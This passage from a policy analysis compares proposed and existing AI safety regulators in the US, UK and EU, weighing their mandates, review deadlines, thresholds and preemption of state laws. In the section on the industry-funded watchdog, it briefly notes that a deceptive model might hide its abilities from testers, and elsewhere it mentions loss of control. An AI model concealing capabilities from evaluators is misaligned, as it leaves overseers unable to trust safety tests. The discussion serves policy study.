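The law also doesn't require any agency to make catastrophes less likely. Companies report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The easiest things to check are whether a company published its safety plan and reported on time, so those may become the measure of success by default. The reports are still useful, because without them legislators would have much less evidence for choosing a target later.

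New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and creates a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. An attack that killed 70 people would have met California's threshold of 50 but not New York's original one, and there is no obvious way to show that 50 is better than 100.

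### An industry-funded watchdog

Several 2026 proposals borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June, according to Lawfare. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his own version in July. Within days, news emerged that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Eastland and Cook wrote that it was still unclear which tests the administration's plan would require or who would pay for them.

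Under Hassabis's more specific proposal, companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the new body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Nguyen and colleagues explain that participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of selling a model in the United States. A board of independent technical experts would review the models, and the industry would pay.

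Of these three risks, deception is the hardest to test for. A model that can't write a computer virus will fail a hacking test, but a model that is very good at deception might hide that ability from its testers. A body that judged itself by test results could therefore look most successful on deception just as the problem got worse.

Supporters stress speed and money. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues that company fees would pay for evaluators and equipment without waiting for Congress to approve a budget each year. It also quotes CAISI's view that frontier testing needs "quick-turnaround" evaluations. An Economist article republished by Mint supports a similar hybrid regulator because frontier models could help people hack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and because the government had been making up rules as it went along.

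Nguyen and colleagues compare company funding to banks paying the agencies that rated their bonds, an arrangement that undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would keep AI companies' money away from whoever decides what counts as safe. They also want protected funding for assessments of privacy and other rights, much like the reserve in the combined draft.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries instead that if the law made membership a condition of releasing a model, the body could shut a company out of the market by expelling it. This is a good argument for giving the body a short list of grounds on which it may act. If it could act only on cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, it would find it harder to exclude a newcomer when its real motive was to limit competition.

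OpenAI, meanwhile, confirmed in September that it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch the body by early 2027 with no government oversight. If so, nobody outside the industry would have the authority to add to the body's list of risks or punish it for failing.

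### When the review deadline becomes the target

The only number in a safety body's mandate may be its deadline for reviewing models. OpenAI's policy blueprint of June 2026 would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release. But Khan points out that CAISI could not block a model, and that the company could release it anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish its evaluations on time.

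Suppose an office has three testing teams and a thorough review takes one team 30 days. If six companies submit models in the same month, the office can review three models thoroughly and let the other three be released untested, or it can spend 15 days on each of the six. A legislator who asked what share of reviews finished on time would hear 50% in the first case and 100% in the second, so the office would learn to do shorter reviews.

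The pressure would be stronger than in the drug reviews described earlier, because a medicine doesn't go on sale automatically when the Food and Drug Administration misses its deadline. Hassabis's 30-day review could create similar pressure even without automatic release, since a company could say exactly how much each extra day cost it.

The law should therefore state what happens if a review isn't finished within 30 days. It could let the reviewers extend the deadline once if they publish a reason, and pause the deadline while a company is withholding information. An independent team could also spend longer retesting a random sample of approved models. The share found to have serious problems would give legislators a measure of the reviews' thoroughness to use alongside the measure of their speed.

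### Anthropic's framework and Amodei's outline

Anthropic has made three proposals with different scopes. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, would give the government legal authority to stop or discourage the release of any model that carries a serious risk of catastrophe. It covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. In an essay of the same name, Amodei compares the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's control over aircraft and says the blocking power "must be scoped" to those four risks, with protection against political favouritism.

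The framework uses numerical thresholds to determine which companies it covers. A company would fall under it only after training a model with over 10²⁵ calculations, and only if its yearly AI revenue was above $500 million or its AI research and development budget was above $1 billion. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. These duties would not give the agency a limit on acceptable risk.

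The thresholds also leave a gap. A company with $100 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt even if its model could help someone design a virus. Lowering the thresholds would close the gap but invite an objection that David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, made to Amodei's later plan. He called it "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of regulation while makers of small custom models can't. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports his remarks and the reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that users can download and alter.

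In October Anthropic gave members of Congress the narrower draft bill described in the introduction. A company spokesperson told The Business Times that the bill represented the June framework (*Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*). But the bill leaves out automated AI research, and it would let the government block a model only if the risk was imminent and passed a threshold of 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Only the Commerce Department could request a halt, and only federal judges in Washington could order one, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

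The numbers are almost the same as California's, but they would have a very different effect. California uses them to decide which risks a company must write about, so a threshold that is too high means a shorter report. Under the draft bill, a threshold that is too high might leave officials unable to block a model that seemed likely to help kill 40 people. The word "imminent" would limit them further, because a thief might keep a stolen model for a year before using it, and a model that speeds up AI research might be several generations away from causing direct harm.

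Amodei's outline of November 2026 goes much further than the bill. Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they begin to train it or use it internally, and the government could stop a training run as well as a release. Parekh describes the combination as close to a licence to train, since the agency could act without an imminent risk. The outline has a single implicit goal, that safety keeps up with capability, but the agency would still have to decide what counts as keeping up.

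The outline also adds national security to the risks the government would test for, which makes an otherwise short list much more open-ended. Officials could use it to cover a real but unforeseen danger, or to hold back a model that merely embarrassed them. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. That would help, but defining national security would help more.

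Common Dreams collected several criticisms of the outline. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks it would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for them, since the only federal bill it has promoted is the weak one from October. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators don't know how to tell which models will become dangerous, so approving models one by one could end up endorsing risky companies.

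Bullock doubts Anthropic's sincerity, but a legislature doesn't have to rely on it and can write the stronger bill itself. Westover and Sheffield's objection is harder to answer because it applies to any body that approves individual models, however many harms it lists.

### Leaving other harms to the states

Anthropic would leave child safety and consumer protection to the states. It opposes any federal law that overrides state AI laws unless that law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Even then, Anthropic would let the federal law override state laws only on the specific safety matters it covers. According to Parekh, by November Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a "floor" that states could exceed in most areas.

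This division of labour is sensible if the states cover what the federal agency leaves out. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children to take breaks. A federal agency that ignored chatbots would therefore do little harm to users in California, but a teenager in a state without such a law would have to rely on general consumer law.

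A law may not be enough if it is poorly enforced. New York City requires employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation. His own auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. A drafter who leaves discrimination out of a federal mandate because local law covers it should first find out how many cases the local regulator has brought.

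Federal law must also leave states enough room to regulate AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce their general privacy, consumer and civil rights laws. But some harms begin in training. For example, a company might train a chatbot to keep people talking because long conversations bring in more money. A state could require warnings on the chatbot but might not be allowed to restrict that kind of training.

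OpenAI's blueprint would also override state laws, which Khan sees as a further danger because Congress could do this in a day, while the federal tests meant to replace those laws could take years to develop. She calls limiting "safety" to catastrophic risks defensible but also convenient for AI companies, because it omits the harms that most AI regulation addresses, such as discrimination and fraud. Even a narrow mandate may not be easy to check. Khan notes that two of the blueprint's main risks, loss of control and AI that improves itself, have no accepted measure.

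In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate to let states go beyond federal standards. They also wanted the government, rather than AI companies, to set those standards. Their position has since gained support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER bill to override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte has not yet agreed.

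No state is well placed to deal with a gradual loss of human influence, or with a company or government that uses AI to seize power. These harms are national or global, and no state agency is responsible for them, so mandates that leave ordinary harms to the states don't solve this problem.

### A commission, a charter authority and a ban

Sunstein's proposed AI Regulatory Commission would have no stated objective. He suggests that it might have to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation. Congress could use that report to write an objective, perhaps by requiring itself to vote on one within a year. Until then, the commissioners would choose their own. He says they might consult officials such as the Secretaries of Defense and State and the head of the White House budget office. None of these officials is responsible for discrimination or child safety, so consulting them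 would probably push the commission towards security and cost.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework is far broader. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new National AI Charter Authority. Companies could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them. They would have to put a union representative on the board, pay for copyrighted material, and prove in government laboratories that high-risk systems were safe.

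Jayapal's framework resembles the broad draft, but many of its goals are rules for companies to follow, so the authority wouldn't have to weigh them against one another. An inspector can check whether a company owns a data centre or has a union representative on its board. The authority would have to make difficult judgements mainly when deciding whether a system was safe enough, or when enforcing companies' general duty to prevent "public harm". Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the framework by comparing AI companies to banks and nuclear operators, which must also meet public terms before doing business.

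The framework is not yet a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company". Asking Congress to approve the largest companies individually could also bring back the political pressure that an agency is supposed to reduce, because each company would need new approval every ten years and would have a strong incentive to lobby Congress before the vote.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulations. In Common Dreams, Sanders compares AI development to a car racing towards a cliff, and says the driver needs to brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable.

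A ban on superintelligence gives whoever enforces it a single goal, with no others to weigh against it. But the enforcer would have to know when a company had broken the ban. According to WLRN, the sponsors define superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans. If matching people at some tasks is enough, the ban would outlaw products already on sale. If a system has to match people at every task, a company could keep a very dangerous model legal by leaving it bad at something harmless, such as crossword puzzles. The ban would also do nothing about harm from weaker systems, which is why the sponsors also want wider regulations.

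The pause would end once comprehensive regulations were in place. Companies that wanted to resume work would therefore have a reason to support the weakest law that qualified, and campaigners who wanted the pause to last would have a reason to oppose even a good one.

### The mandates side by side

In the table, a target means a number that defines success for the body, so a number that only determines which companies or harms a law covers doesn't count.

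| Body or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Objective | Target | Main omissions | Ranked goals? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Operating, no statute | Understand serious security risks | None | Bias, free speech | No | Ministers, Parliament |
| US CAISI | Operating, voluntary tests | Test for security risks, support innovation | None | Bias, consumer harms | No | Commerce Secretary, Congress |
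| EU AI Office | Enforcing since August | Safety, rights, market, innovation | None | Few on paper | Not clearly | EU courts |
| California and New York laws | In force; from January 2027 | Make catastrophic risks public | None | Smaller and cumulative harms | One goal | State legislatures |
| Hassabis's standards body | Proposal | Find cyber, biological and deceptive abilities | None, but a 30-day review | Jobs, privacy, inequality | No | Federal supervisor |
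| AI Regulatory Commission | Proposal | Not stated | None | Not stated | No | Courts |
| National AI Charter Authority | Framework, no bill | Prevent public harm, enforce charter terms | None | Few | No | Congress, state attorneys general |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Bill | Prevent superintelligence | None | Harm from weaker AI | One goal | Depends on the enforcer |
| Anthropic's June framework | Proposal | Prevent four catastrophic risks | None | Child safety, consumer protection | One goal | Courts, under the October draft |
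| Amodei's November outline | Proposal | Keep safety level with capability | None | Mostly left to states | One goal | Defined administrative process |
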